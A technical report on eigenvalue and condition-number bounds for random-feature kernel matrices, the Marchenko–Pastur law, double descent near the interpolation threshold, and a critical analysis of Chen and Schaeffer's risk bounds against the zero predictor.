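The matrices (XᵀX)^⊙k have no negative eigenvalues, because ⟨x, z⟩^k is the inner product of two vectors, one listing all products of k coordinates of x and the other listing the same products for z. The smallest eigenvalue of K_ℓ is therefore at least R_ℓ, and that of K is at least R_ℓ − 0.354R_ℓ, which exceeds ½R_ℓ. For the diagonals to agree, R_ℓ must exclude the constant term ζ_0². Wang and Zhu's printed definition includes this term, but their worked example removes it.

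The table gives R_ℓ as a share of the diagonal of K for several features. For Fourier features with Gaussian weights and inputs of length 1, the kernel is exp(−σ²)exp(σ²⟨x, z⟩), so the share in degree k is exp(−σ²)σ^(2k)/k!.

| Features | Above degree 1 | Above degree 3 | Above degree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of ⟨x, ω⟩ | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| ReLU | 0.18 | 0.023 | 0.0026 |
| Fourier, σ = 1 | 0.26 | 0.019 | 0.00000001 |
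| Fourier, σ = 3 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.29 |

The sign function has a jump and the ReLU has a kink, so the share of their kernels above a given degree falls slowly as the degree increases. Fourier features are smooth, and at σ = 1 almost nothing remains above degree 10, but tripling the frequency scale restores a large built-in ridge. The kernel of a polynomial activation of degree ℓ has nothing above degree ℓ, which explains why the rank of such features is limited.

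The required ℓ depends on the number of inputs. If the number of random inputs on the unit sphere grows like d^α, ℓ = ⌊2α⌋ is enough, where ⌊2α⌋ is 2α rounded down. (Wang and Zhu print 2⌊α⌋, which is too small when α = 1.5.) More inputs in the same dimension therefore leave a smaller ridge.

With ReLU features and 150 random inputs, the two conditions typically hold for ℓ = 1 only in about 14,000 dimensions or more, and they then guarantee λ_min(K) ≥ 0.045. For ℓ = 3, roughly 820 dimensions are enough, but the lower bound is only 0.0056. The true λ_min(K) in 820 dimensions is probably about 0.17. The bound is much lower because it omits the degree-2 part and the degree-1 part, which also has a positive smallest eigenvalue when d exceeds m.

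K can be poorly conditioned even when λ_min(K) is large, because the constant term of the expansion adds ζ_0² to every entry of K, which creates one eigenvalue that grows with m. For 150 perpendicular inputs and ReLU features, the largest eigenvalue is about 24 and the smallest 0.34, so the condition number is about 71. Subtracting the average feature value removes the constant term and reduces the condition number to 1 in this example.

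### Lower bounds for separated inputs

Wang and Zhu's conditions fail when some inputs point in similar directions. Becchetti and colleagues need only the condition of their rank theorem, that all angles lie between θ and π − θ. Their proof, which builds on earlier work by others, discards all degrees up to ℓ. The discarded terms have no negative eigenvalues, so this can only lower λ_min. In what remains, each diagonal entry is R_ℓ and each off-diagonal entry is at most R_ℓ(cos θ)^(ℓ+1) in absolute value. By Gershgorin's theorem,

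λ_min(K) ≥ R_ℓ (1 − (m − 1)(cos θ)^(ℓ+1)).

The bracket is at least ½ once the degree ℓ reaches about 2 log(2m)/θ². For ReLU features, R_ℓ falls like ℓ^(−3/2), so λ_min(K) is at least of order θ³/(log m)^(3/2). For sign features, R_ℓ falls like ℓ^(−1/2), so λ_min(K) is at least of order θ/√(log m).

For 100 inputs at least 0.1 radians apart, ℓ has to be about 1,055, and the argument gives λ_min(K) ≥ 6 × 10⁻⁷ for ReLU features. Three inputs in one plane, 0.1 radians apart, limit λ_min(K) to 7 × 10⁻⁵, a much tighter limit than the 2.4 × 10⁻³ from a single pair at that angle. In a combination of the three that cancels linear functions, a ReLU feature contributes only when its kink falls between the inputs. This happens with probability of order θ, and the squared contribution is then of order θ², so the expected squared contribution is of order θ³. The power θ³ in the lower bound is therefore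 correct, and only the constant and the logarithm could be improved.

| Features | Limit from one close pair | Lower bound on λ_min(K) for m inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Order θ | Order θ/√(log m) |
| ReLU | Order θ² | Order θ³/(log m)^(3/2) |
| Fourier, Gaussian weights | Order θ² | No fixed power of θ, since each extra input in a row can add a factor of order θ² |

Besides the random-feature part, the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer ReLU network has a part that comes from training the first-layer weights. This second part uses the derivative of the ReLU, which jumps from 0 to 1, so it is rougher than the ReLU features. Becchetti and colleagues credit Song (2026) with a sharp lower bound of order θ/√(log m) on its smallest eigenvalue. Adding the random-feature part cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue, so the bound also holds for the whole kernel, but not for a random-feature model,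 where the first layer stays fixed.

*Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) gives a bound without the logarithm of m, but with a dependence on the dimension. For inputs on the unit sphere that are at least a distance δ apart, with d ≥ 3, the lower bound is of order

δ² / (1 + d log(1/δ)/log d)³.

With d = 10 and δ = 0.1, this expression is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁶. The theorem applies to networks of finite width, and the width required is inversely proportional to the bound. The upper limit from the closest pair is of order δ, so a considerable gap remains.

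Bounds based on angles fail for inputs that are multiples of each other, such as (1, 0) and (2, 0) in the earlier rank-1 example. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) appends a 1 to every input before scaling it to length 1. The appended 1 turns the two inputs into (1, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 1), which point in different directions.

### The trade-off between accuracy and conditioning

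Raising the frequency scale until K is close to the identity has a cost, which numerical analysts know from interpolation with kernels. Every function that the kernel can represent has a norm, which corresponds to the length of the coefficient vector in the limit of infinitely many features. Fix the training inputs and a new input x. The power function P(x) is the largest error at x that the minimum-norm interpolator can make on a noiseless target of norm at most 1. Let u be the function of smallest norm that equals 1 at x and 0 at every training input. Schaback (2022), in *Small Errors Imply Large Instabilities*, states the trade-off as an equation:

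P(x)² ‖u‖² = 1.

One half of the proof uses the target u/‖u‖, which has norm 1 and labels that are all zero. The fit is therefore the zero function, and the error at x is 1/‖u‖. The other half shows that no target gives a larger error. The error function, target minus fit, is zero at every training input and has norm at most 1, by the same Pythagoras argument as for coefficient vectors, so its value at x cannot exceed 1/‖u‖.

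The norm of u measures instability. If x is added to the training set, changing its label by 1 changes the fitted function by exactly u. This change is larger when the other inputs determine the value at x more accurately.

The link to eigenvalues is an inequality that Schaback had proved more than 25 years earlier. Let K⁺ be the kernel matrix with x added to the training inputs. Then ‖u‖² is a diagonal entry of the inverse of K⁺, so it is at most 1/λ_min(K⁺), and

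λ_min(K⁺) ≤ P(x)².

In the example of two inputs with similarity 0.99, if one is the training input and the other is x, then P(x)² = 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02 and λ_min(K⁺) = 0.01. The worst error is only 0.14, but u has norm 7.1.

If all the eigenvalues of K⁺ are above 0.9, the worst error at x over targets of norm 1 is at least about 0.95. For a kernel with k(0) = 1, the zero predictor has a worst error of 1 on the same targets, so interpolation improves the worst case by at most about 5%. The error for a particular target may be much smaller.

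Choosing the kernel's width involves this trade-off between conditioning and accuracy. According to *Learning a robust shape parameter for RBF approximation* (2024), narrowing a Gaussian kernel on fixed inputs (raising σ) improves the condition number but makes the interpolant less accurate. *Mapping for Approximation* (2026) reports that wide, flat kernels often give small errors but severely ill-conditioned matrices. Schaback's equation alone does not determine the best width for a given target, because it holds for each kernel separately and changing σ also changes which functions have a small norm.

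Rewriting the same fit in a different basis does not avoid the trade-off, because P(x) and u do not depend on the basis. Changing the fitting rule can avoid it by giving up some accuracy for stability, as a ridge penalty does.

The equation measures instability by the norm of the fitted function, which can overstate the effect of noise on predictions. Schaback cites a result that, for kernels of limited smoothness and inputs that fill a region evenly, a unit change in one label changes the fitted values by a bounded amount, however many inputs there are. The fitted values can therefore stay stable even as the distance between the closest inputs shrinks and λ_min(K) tends to zero.

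## What happens as the number of features passes the number of samples?

A is badly conditioned at the interpolation threshold, N = m, even when the limiting kernel matrix K is close to the identity. With 100 samples (m = 100), if the entries of A behave like independent random numbers, the condition number of A is typically a few hundred at N = 100, about 6 at N = 200 and about 2 at N = 1,000. The risk often peaks at N = m too, but beyond the peak it can rise again while the condition number keeps falling.

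### Why a square matrix is badly conditioned

The last row of A is the sum of a part in the span of the other m − 1 rows and a remainder r perpendicular to them. If N = m, only one direction is perpendicular to the other rows, and r is the last row's component along it. If the features have absolute value 1, the last row has squared length N. If that row also has no preferred direction, about 1/N of its squared length lies along any one direction, so ‖r‖² is about 1.

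If the coefficient vector is the unit vector along r (conjugated if complex), the predictions are zero at the first m − 1 samples and ‖r‖ at the last one, so s_min is at most ‖r‖, which is about 1. The squared singular values average N, so s_max is at least √N, and the condition number is at least about √N.

With more features than samples, the other m − 1 rows leave N − m + 1 dimensions free, so ‖r‖² is about N − m + 1. At N = 2m, this is already about half the row's squared length.

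Chen and Schaeffer make the argument precise for Fourier features. The inputs and weights are Gaussian with variances γ² and σ² per coordinate, and N = m. The expected extreme eigenvalues of K_N then satisfy

E λ_min ≤ 1/N + √(1 − 1/N) / (4γ²σ² + 1)^(d/4) and E λ_max ≥ 2 − 1/N.

For the first bound, let u be a unit coefficient vector whose predictions are zero at all samples but the last. Then λ_min(K_N) is at most 1/N times the squared prediction at the last sample, which is

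Σ ū_j u_k exp(i⟨x_N, ω_k − ω_j⟩), summed over all j and k.

The terms with j = k add up to 1. Since u depends on the other samples and the weights but not on x_N, averaging over x_N turns each remaining exponential into exp(−γ²‖ω_k − ω_j‖²/2), which is tiny when the frequencies are far apart. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and averaging over the weights then gives the second term of the bound. The test vector for the largest eigenvalue is the first row, scaled to length 1. That row contributes 1, and each of the other N − 1 rows adds at least 1/N on average.

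If (4γ²σ² + 1)^(d/4) is at least N, the first bound is at most 2/N. By Markov's inequality, λ_min(K_N) is then below 1/√N with probability at least 1 − 2/√N. For N = 10,000, A therefore has a condition number above 10 with probability at least 98%.

The true value is probably in the tens of thousands, because the argument uses only a direction tied to a single row, and combinations of all the rows give much worse conditioning. Fernandez and Polavarapu (2026), in *Intermediate Singular Values of Random Matrices Under Second-Moment and Anti-Concentration Assumptions*, study square matrices whose entries are independent, have mean zero and variance 1, and are not too concentrated near any one value. They show that the l-th smallest singular value is of order l/√m, with a failure probability that shrinks exponentially in l. The smallest is therefore of order 1/√m. If the entries don't have heavy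 tails, the largest is about 2√m, so the condition number is of order m. Several singular values are small at once, since the tenth smallest is only about ten times the smallest.

Part of the peak does not depend on the features being random. While N is below m, adding a feature cannot raise the smallest singular value, s_min, or lower the largest. The condition number therefore never falls as N increases to m, as *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) points out. Beyond N = m, adding a column w to A adds ww* to AA*, which lowers no eigenvalue, so s_min cannot fall. The largest singular value may also grow, so some features can still increase the condition number.

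The peak is at N = m only if no features or samples are redundant. If every feature appears twice, the rank of A reaches m only at N = 2m, and the peak moves there. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) shows in a linear-regression example that such redundancy can move the threshold arbitrarily.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Away from the threshold, random matrix theory gives the condition number almost exactly. The eigenvalue range that the Marchenko–Pastur law gave earlier for K_N can be derived in a few lines. We assume, as before, that the entries of A are independent with mean zero and variance 1, and that m/N tends to a number y below 1 as m and N grow.

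Let g(z) be the average of 1/(λ − z) over all m eigenvalues λ of K_N. Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, give the equation that g satisfies for a general K. When K is the identity, it reduces to g = 1/(1 − y − yzg − z), or

yz g² − (1 − y − z) g + 1 = 0.

Eigenvalues lie where g has a nonzero imaginary part as z approaches the real line from above. The quadratic has real coefficients for real z, so this happens where its discriminant is negative, which means (1 − y − z)² < 4yz. The solutions are the numbers z with

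(1 − √y)² < z < (1 + √y)².

The singular values of A are √N times the square roots of these eigenvalues, so they lie between √N − √m and √N + √m. Hence

κ(A) ≈ (1 + √(m/N)) / (1 − √(m/N)),

where κ(A) is the condition number of A. Setting z = 0 in the equation also gives the average of 1/λ, which is 1/(1 − y) = N/(N − m). This average determines how much label noise adds to the coefficients.

| N/m | Range of eigenvalues of K_N | κ(A) | Average of 1/λ |
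|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.002 to 3.8 | 42 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.09 to 2.9 | 5.8 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.25 to 2.25 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 1.9 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 1.2 | 1.01 |

Doubling the number of features from the threshold thus removes most of the problem. The formula is symmetric in m and N, so having half as many features as samples gives the same condition number as having twice as many.

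The law describes the bulk of the eigenvalues, so a few could lie outside the range without contradicting it, as Fan and Wang warn. A theorem in Rudelson and Vershynin's survey *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010) rules this out in the limit when the entries are independent and have a finite fourth moment. For standard Gaussian entries, the survey also gives a bound at finite size, under which all singular values lie between √N − √m − t and √N + √m + t with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²/2). At N = m, the predicted lower edge is zero, so estimating how small s_min is requires finer results, such as the order 1/√m.

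For random features, the entries in a column are not independent, because they share a weight vector. Fan and Wang consider nearly perpendicular inputs and smooth features φ(⟨x, ω⟩), scaled to have mean zero and variance 1. As m, N and d grow in proportion, the eigenvalues of K_N are distributed as if the columns of A were Gaussian vectors with covariance K. If φ also has no linear term in its Hermite expansion, the Marchenko–Pastur law holds exactly in the limit. In simulations with ReLU features, *The Slow Deterioration of the Generalization Error of the Random Feature Model* (2020) finds the same pattern in the small eigenvalues, with a long tail at N = m and no outliers near zero at other ratios.

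Under the law, 150 samples need about 1,050 features to keep the eigenvalues between 0.1 and 1.9. The upper limit determines this number, since about 320 features are enough to keep the smallest eigenvalue above 0.1. With about 380 features or more, the law puts the condition number of A below 4.4, the bound that Chen and Schaeffer's theorem guarantees.

The difference between a limit and a finite matrix explains little of the gap between 1,050 features and the theorem's 68,700. If the matrix entries were independent Gaussians, the finite-size bound would guarantee the same range with 98% probability at about 1,630 features.

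A high-probability bound on the condition number doesn't by itself bound its mean. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the expected condition number is bounded for the Gaussian matrices on which gradient descent needs a bounded expected number of steps, and that it diverges if N/m tends to 1. But they also construct a continuous, light-tailed distribution of matrix entries for which the expected condition number is infinite.

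### A complete risk calculation

Poggio, Kur and Banburski (2019), in *Double descent in the condition number*, point out that the condition number follows a curve resembling the test-error curves of interpolating models. Researchers had seen a peak in test error long before Belkin and colleagues named the pattern double descent. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) credits Opper and colleagues with an early theoretical result and Duin with the first such curves on real data plotted against the number of features.

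The simplest model in which both curves have exact formulas uses N independent standard Gaussian features. The target is a linear function of them with coefficient vector β, and the labels contain independent noise of variance ν². *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) describes such features as white noise that is often of little practical use but good for teaching. For these features, the risk is again the squared distance between ĉ and β.

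The labels are Aβ + e, where e is the noise. The minimum-norm fit is therefore

ĉ = Πβ + A*(AA*)⁻¹e,

where Π projects onto the row space of A. The error β − ĉ has two perpendicular parts, and their squared lengths add.

One part is β − Πβ, the component of the true coefficients that the training data cannot determine. The row space is a random m-dimensional subspace of N-dimensional space with no preferred direction, so Πβ retains a fraction m/N of ‖β‖² on average, and the expected squared norm of β − Πβ is ‖β‖²(1 − m/N).

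The other part is the minimum-norm fit to the noise. Its expected squared length is ν² times the sum of the diagonal entries of (AA*)⁻¹. The last of these entries is the squared length of the shortest coefficient vector that predicts 1 at the last sample and 0 at the others. That vector is r/‖r‖², with r the same perpendicular remainder as before, so the entry equals 1/‖r‖². For Gaussian features, ‖r‖² is a sum of N − m + 1 squared independent standard Gaussians, and the average of its inverse is 1/(N − m − 1). The same holds for every other row, so for N ≥ m + 2,

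risk = ‖β‖²(1 − m/N) + ν²m/(N − m − 1).

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proves a more general version that also covers targets that depend on features missing from the model. Any single draw has a finite risk, but the expected risk is infinite for N = m and N = m + 1 because ‖r‖² is then too often close to zero.

For 100 samples, ‖β‖² = 1 and ν² = 0.25, the formula gives the following values. The last column comes from the Marchenko–Pastur law.

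| N | Error from missing directions | Error from noise | Risk | κ(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.09 | 2.78 | 2.87 | 42 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.99 | 1.2 |

The noise term creates the peak near N = 100, where the fit is much worse than predicting zero everywhere, which has a risk of 1. As N grows past 100, the noise term vanishes and the condition number approaches 1, but the risk approaches that of the zero predictor because 100 labels give information about an ever smaller share of β.

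Beyond the threshold, the risk is lowest at N = 202. As N increases further, the risk rises while the conditioning keeps improving. Hastie and colleagues find such a minimum whenever the signal strength ‖β‖² exceeds the noise level ν². Otherwise, the risk falls towards that of the zero predictor but stays above it.

Each row of the table is a separate learning problem, because the target depends on all N features and so changes with N. Varying the number of samples, m, keeps the target fixed. With N = 200 and the same β and noise level, the risk is 0.75 with 100 samples and rises to 5.3 with 190, where the matrix is close to square. With 400 samples, ordinary least squares has a risk of ν²N/(m − N − 1), or 0.25. More data can therefore make this fit much worse before making it better. The condition number is 5.8 with both 100 and 400 samples, although the risk is three times as high with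 100.

Belkin and colleagues vary N while keeping the target fixed. Their target depends on 100 Gaussian features, and they fit only a random subset of N of them. In their example, with 40 samples, ‖β‖² = 1 and ν² = 0.04, the formula gives a risk of 1.7 with 20 features, 25 with 42, and 0.63 with all 100. The second descent ends at the lowest risk for any N, well below the zero predictor's risk of 1.

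The omitted features act as extra noise because the model cannot represent their contribution to the labels. With 42 features, the omitted ones account for nearly all of the risk, which would still be about 24 without label noise. The same paper proves that the peak also appears without label noise when A is a random submatrix of the discrete Fourier transform matrix. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) derives the corresponding risk formulas for noisy labels.

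### Experiments with random Fourier features

In the three-dimensional experiment with 100 samples described earlier, Chen and Schaeffer plotted the risk and the condition number for up to 500 features. They fitted a random linear function of the inputs by least squares or minimum-norm interpolation, measured the risk on 1,000 new inputs and averaged over ten trials. They used Fourier features, with and without label noise, and ReLU features. In all three cases, both curves peaked at 100 features, and the risk was lowest at some larger number of features.

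According to the journal version, one unit on the plots is 2,900 for the risk and 48,000 for the condition number. The zero predictor has an average risk of 1 on these targets. A fit with a risk of a hundredth of a unit, almost invisible on the plot, would have 29 times the zero predictor's risk. The plot therefore doesn't show whether the fits beyond the peak are useful.

Chen and Schaeffer's theorem doesn't explain the peak in this experiment either, because its bound at N = m allows the expected smallest eigenvalue to be as large as 0.78.

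Liao, Couillet and Mahoney (2020), in *A random matrix analysis of random Fourier features*, calculate the test error of random Fourier features without assuming Gaussian inputs, in the limit where the number of samples, the input dimension and the number of frequencies grow in proportion. Each frequency gives two features, a cosine and a sine, so the threshold, again at N = m, is reached when there are half as many frequencies as samples.

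In this limit, replacing K_N by K would give incorrect error values. The correct calculation divides the cosine part of K by 1 + δ_cos and the sine part by 1 + δ_sin, where δ_cos and δ_sin solve a pair of equations. As the ridge penalty λ falls to zero, δ_cos and δ_sin stay finite if N is above m but grow like 1/λ if N is below m. Liao, Couillet and Mahoney call this change a phase transition. At N = m, the predicted test error diverges as λ falls to zero if the test inputs differ enough from the training inputs.

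Experiments on MNIST images of the digits 3 and 7 tested the predictions. With 500 training images and λ equal to 10⁻⁷ or 0.001, the measured test error peaked sharply at the threshold, as predicted. With λ equal to 1 or 10, the error fell steadily as the number of features grew.

Another experiment, also with N = m = 1,024, used test inputs made by adding Gaussian noise to the training images, with unchanged labels. The test error was as low as the training error when the noise variance was below λ, and grew in proportion to the variance above that level. The peak is therefore absent at inputs very close to the training data, although the feature matrix is as badly conditioned as before.

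### Does the condition number cause the peak in the risk?

*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) gives the usual explanation, which is that the nearly square matrix has a large condition number, and this leads to a peak in the test error. Chen and Schaeffer likewise attribute the double descent of the risk to the double descent of the condition number, and *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* calls the condition number the underlying driver of the test error.

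The Gaussian model supports part of this. Small singular values raise the condition number and amplify whatever part of the labels the model cannot represent, whether noise or the effect of missing features. This amplification produces the peak in test error, which is why the condition number and test error peak at the same N.

But amplification does no harm when the labels are noiseless and the model includes every feature that the target uses, as in the sea-temperature reconstructions with neither noise nor unmodelled variation. At N = m, the matrix is invertible with probability one and the fit recovers β exactly, so the risk is zero even though the condition number is at its worst. With more features, the condition number improves, but the risk rises to 1 − m/N times that of the zero predictor.

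The condition number also does not depend on the target. In the example of Belkin and colleagues with 40 samples, any 14 of the 100 Gaussian features give a matrix with the same distribution and a condition number of about 3.9. If the features are chosen at random, the risk is about 1.4, which is worse than the zero predictor's. If instead the squared coefficients fall off like 1/j² and the model uses the 14 features with the largest coefficients, the risk is about 0.08. Adding the other 86 features would then raise the risk to 0.63, but the condition number only from 3.9 to 4.4.

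## What do the conditioning theorems prove about test error?

Chen and Schaeffer use their conditioning theorem to derive an upper bound on the risk of the minimum-norm fit, but this bound is larger than the risk of predicting zero everywhere. The theorem's hypotheses, which the bound also assumes, make it very likely that the fit exists and has stable coefficients, but they also leave it able to learn almost nothing about new inputs.

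### The targets and the bound

The bound covers targets that are weighted averages of the features. If ρ is the probability density of the weights, such a target has the form

f(x) = ∫ a(ω) φ(x, ω) ρ(ω) dω

for some bounded function a. The norm ‖f‖_ρ is the largest absolute value of a. Since a Fourier feature has absolute value 1, |f(x)| never exceeds ‖f‖_ρ.

With Gaussian weights, a(ω) = 1 gives the bump exp(−σ²‖x‖²/2), which has norm 1. Setting a(ω) = exp(−i⟨z, ω⟩) moves the centre of the bump to z and leaves the norm at 1. Linear functions are unbounded, so they lie outside the class. The risk theorem therefore does not cover the linear targets in Chen and Schaeffer's own experiment.

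The labels are f(x_j) + e_j, where no noise term e_j exceeds E in absolute value. The hypotheses are again N ≥ Cη⁻² m log(2m/δ) and √δ · η · (4γ²σ² + 1)^(d/4) ≥ m. Under them, with probability at least 1 − 8δ, the risk is at most

C̃ √log(1/δ) · [‖f‖_ρ²/√m + B√m (ε²‖f‖_ρ² + E²)].

Here C̃ is a constant, and B = (1 + 3η)/(1 − 3η) is the bound on the condition number of K_N. The quantity ε is of order γσd/√N, ignoring logarithms. Chen and Schaeffer summarise the risk in the noiseless case as being of order 1/√m, with a constant that depends on the dimension and the other parameters.

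For Gaussian noise of standard deviation ν, the theorem holds with E = 2ν, because its proof uses only the length of the noise vector, which is at most 2ν√m with probability at least 1 − δ once m ≥ 2 log(1/δ). They state that, under the same condition and with the same probability, no noise term exceeds 2ν. That can't be right, because about 5% of Gaussian draws exceed two standard deviations.

### How the proof works

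The proof compares the fit with another model g that uses the same random features. The coefficients of g are b_k = a(ω_k)/N, so g(x) is a sample average with expected value f(x) over the random weights. At any one input, the mean squared difference between g and f is at most ‖f‖_ρ²/N. The proof also requires g to be close to f at all the training inputs at once, which is why ε has the extra factor γσd.

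The next step compares the coefficient vectors ĉ and b. Let h = Ab − y be the misfit of g on the training labels, which combines approximation error and noise. Writing A⁺ for the pseudoinverse A*(AA*)⁻¹, we have ĉ = A⁺y = A⁺(Ab − h), and therefore

ĉ − b = −(I − A⁺A)b − A⁺h.

The vector (I − A⁺A)b is the part of b in the null space of A. The training labels contain no information about it, and its length is at most ‖b‖ ≤ ‖f‖_ρ/√N. The vector A⁺h is the minimum-norm fit to the misfit, so its length is at most ‖h‖/s_min. Since ‖h‖ ≤ √m(ε‖f‖_ρ + E) and s_min ≥ √(N(1 − 3η)), this is at most

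√(m/N) · (ε‖f‖_ρ + E)/√(1 − 3η).

It remains to turn the difference in coefficients into a difference in predictions. Chen and Schaeffer imagine m fresh inputs, use the conditioning theorem to bound the average squared difference on them, and add an allowance for the gap between this average and the true mean. The mean squared difference between the fit and g is then at most

[(1 + 3η)N/m + N√(2 log(1/δ)/m)] · ‖ĉ − b‖².

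For large m, the factor in square brackets is of order N/√m. Multiplying it by the ‖f‖_ρ²/N from the null-space part gives ‖f‖_ρ²/√m, and multiplying it by the m/N from the misfit gives the factor √m in front of the noise. Good conditioning therefore limits only the amplified misfit and noise, and even perfect conditioning (B = 1) leaves the term ‖f‖_ρ²/√m unchanged.

The noise term is a poor guide to the effect of noise. It grows tenfold when the number of samples grows a hundredfold, and adding features reduces it only by lowering B. Take the earlier example with 150 samples in 50 dimensions, γ = σ = 1, η = 0.3, δ = 0.01 and 68,700 features. The factor in square brackets is about 17,900. The exact mean squared difference in predictions is v*Gv, where v = ĉ − b and G is the N by N matrix with entries exp(−γ²‖ω_j − ω_k‖²/2). For a typical draw of the weights in 50 dimensions, every eigenvalue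 of G is within about 0.0001 of 1, so the true factor is about 1. Noise of variance ν² adds about ν²m/N, or 0.002ν², to the risk, whereas the bound, with the constants from the published proof, allows about 2,000E².

### A comparison with the zero predictor

A useful bound on the risk should at least be lower than the risk of the zero predictor, which is the mean of |f(x)|² over new inputs. The calculation below was done for this report and does not appear in either version of Chen and Schaeffer's paper.

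Write |f(x)|² as a double average over two independent weight vectors ω and ω′, and average over the Gaussian input x first. This turns exp(i⟨x, ω − ω′⟩) into exp(−γ²‖ω − ω′‖²/2), which is positive. Since |a| never exceeds ‖f‖_ρ,

mean |f|² ≤ ‖f‖_ρ² × average of exp(−γ²‖ω − ω′‖²/2) = ‖f‖_ρ² (1 + 2γ²σ²)^(−d/2).

The bump centred at the origin attains equality. Next, (1 + 2γ²σ²)² is at least 1 + 4γ²σ², so

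(1 + 2γ²σ²)^(−d/2) ≤ (1 + 4γ²σ²)^(−d/4) ≤ √δ · η/m,

where the last inequality is the theorem's own dimension hypothesis. Every target in the class therefore satisfies

mean |f|² ≤ √δ · η · ‖f‖_ρ²/m.

The theorem's bound is at least of order ‖f‖_ρ²/√m, which exceeds the largest possible risk of the zero predictor by a factor of order √m. The unspecified constant C̃ does not close this gap. The 2024 version has the same hypotheses and bound as the preprint, and the explicit constants in its proof make the bound at least 4√log(1/δ) · ‖f‖_ρ²/√m. The theorem is informative only for η below 1/3 and δ below 1/8. Even at those limits, the bound is more than 48√m times the zero predictor's largest possible risk.

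For the example with 150 samples and noiseless labels, the numbers are as follows.

| Quantity | Value as a multiple of ‖f‖_ρ² |
|---|---|
| Bound with 68,700 features | About 12,600 |
| Bound as the number of features grows without limit | 0.70 |
| Risk of the zero predictor | At most 1.2 × 10⁻¹² |

Chen and Schaeffer conclude that N/m need only be logarithmically far from the interpolation threshold for the risk to be small. Their bound can be small compared with ‖f‖_ρ², but the target's mean square is far smaller than the bound.

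Their bound for least squares with fewer features than samples is also larger than the zero predictor's risk. The bound is at least 16ε²‖f‖_ρ², and therefore at least 64‖f‖_ρ²/N. The dimension hypothesis for this case has N in place of m, so the zero predictor's risk is below ‖f‖_ρ²/(8N).

### Why the fit learns so little

The fit here is little better than the zero predictor, though the loose bound alone does not imply this. The fit's value at a new input x is k_N(x)K_N⁻¹y, where k_N(x) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs. When K is close to the identity, different training inputs have almost no similarity to one another, and a new input from the same distribution has almost none to them either. The prediction is therefore close to zero whatever the labels are.

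The size of the effect can be calculated. For noiseless labels, the risk is at least the mean of |f|² minus twice the overlap, where the overlap is the absolute value of the mean of the target (conjugated if complex) times the fit. Let q be the largest factor by which the operation

f(x) → mean over x′ of k_N(x, x′) f(x′)

can multiply the root mean square of a function, where k_N(x, x′) is the empirical similarity of x and x′. If λ_min(K_N) is at least λ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the overlap, averaged over datasets, to mq/λ times the mean of |f|².

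The factor q equals the largest eigenvalue of G divided by N. In the running example, q is about 1/N, so mq is about 0.0022. The conditioning theorem guarantees λ = 0.1 with high probability. On average over datasets that meet this guarantee, the fit's risk is therefore less than 5% lower than the zero predictor's. More generally, mq is typically at most m/N + √δ · η, and the theorem's hypotheses make both terms small.

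This calculation applies to any target chosen before the data are drawn, including linear functions. Ordinary least squares on the raw inputs would recover a noiseless linear function of 50 variables exactly from the same 150 samples. The labels therefore contain enough information to learn such a function, but a model with random Fourier features at this frequency scale cannot learn it.

### A limit on the degree

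Wang and Zhu prove a lower bound on the risk for features of the form φ(⟨x, ω⟩) and nearly perpendicular inputs. The training inputs are fixed unit vectors, and the target is a single neuron ψ(⟨β, x⟩) with a standard Gaussian vector β. Let ℓ be the smallest degree for which the inner products between different inputs become negligible when raised to the power ℓ + 1. The theorem assumes that the new input is nearly perpendicular to the training inputs in a similar sense, and that ψ has a nonzero Hermite coefficient at every degree up to ℓ where φ has one.

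If N is much larger than m, the risk averaged over β, the noise and the new input is at least

Σ ζ_k(ψ)², summed over k > ℓ,

minus an amount that vanishes as m grows. Here ζ_k(ψ) is the Hermite coefficient of ψ of degree k. The theorem covers ridgeless fits as well as ridge regression, and label noise can only raise the lower bound. In this setting, the model can consistently learn only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ or lower.

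This is because a minimum-norm fit is linear in the labels, so it can use only the correlations between them. Over random β, the degree-k parts of the target at inputs x and z have correlation ⟨x, z⟩^k, which is negligible for k above ℓ. If a new input x is exactly perpendicular to all the training inputs, ⟨β, x⟩ is independent of every training label, so no method can do better than predicting the target's average value.

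More nearly perpendicular data improve the conditioning of K but lower the degree that the model can learn. When the target neuron and the features use the same function, the unavoidable risk is R_ℓ, the sum of the function's squared coefficients above degree ℓ. Wang and Zhu's conditioning result guarantees that λ_min(K) is at least ½R_ℓ, so a larger guarantee comes with a larger unavoidable risk. At ℓ = 1, this risk is about 0.09 for ReLU, compared with 0.5 for the zero predictor, and 0.36 for the sign function, compared with 1.

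The lower bound is an average over random directions β, so it does not rule out a better fit to a particular neuron. It also does not guarantee that the fit learns the part of degree ℓ or lower.

### The risk and an upper bound on the risk

In the abstract of their preprint, Chen and Schaeffer say they prove that the risk exhibits double descent because the condition number does. In the published abstract, they claim this only for an upper bound on the risk. They also claim in the preprint abstract that, for least squares and sparse regression, the risk decreases as m and N increase, even with noisy labels, but they limit this claim to noiseless labels in the published version. In the body of the published paper, they still introduce their risk bounds as showing that double descent of the risk is a consequence of the condition number.

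An upper bound on the risk can peak where the risk itself does not, so proving a peak at N = m requires a lower bound on the risk there that exceeds upper bounds on the risk on either side. Chen and Schaeffer prove that the matrix is badly conditioned at N = m, but they give no lower bound on the risk. When the labels are noiseless and the model contains every feature that the target uses, the risk at N = m can be zero, as in the Gaussian example of the previous section.

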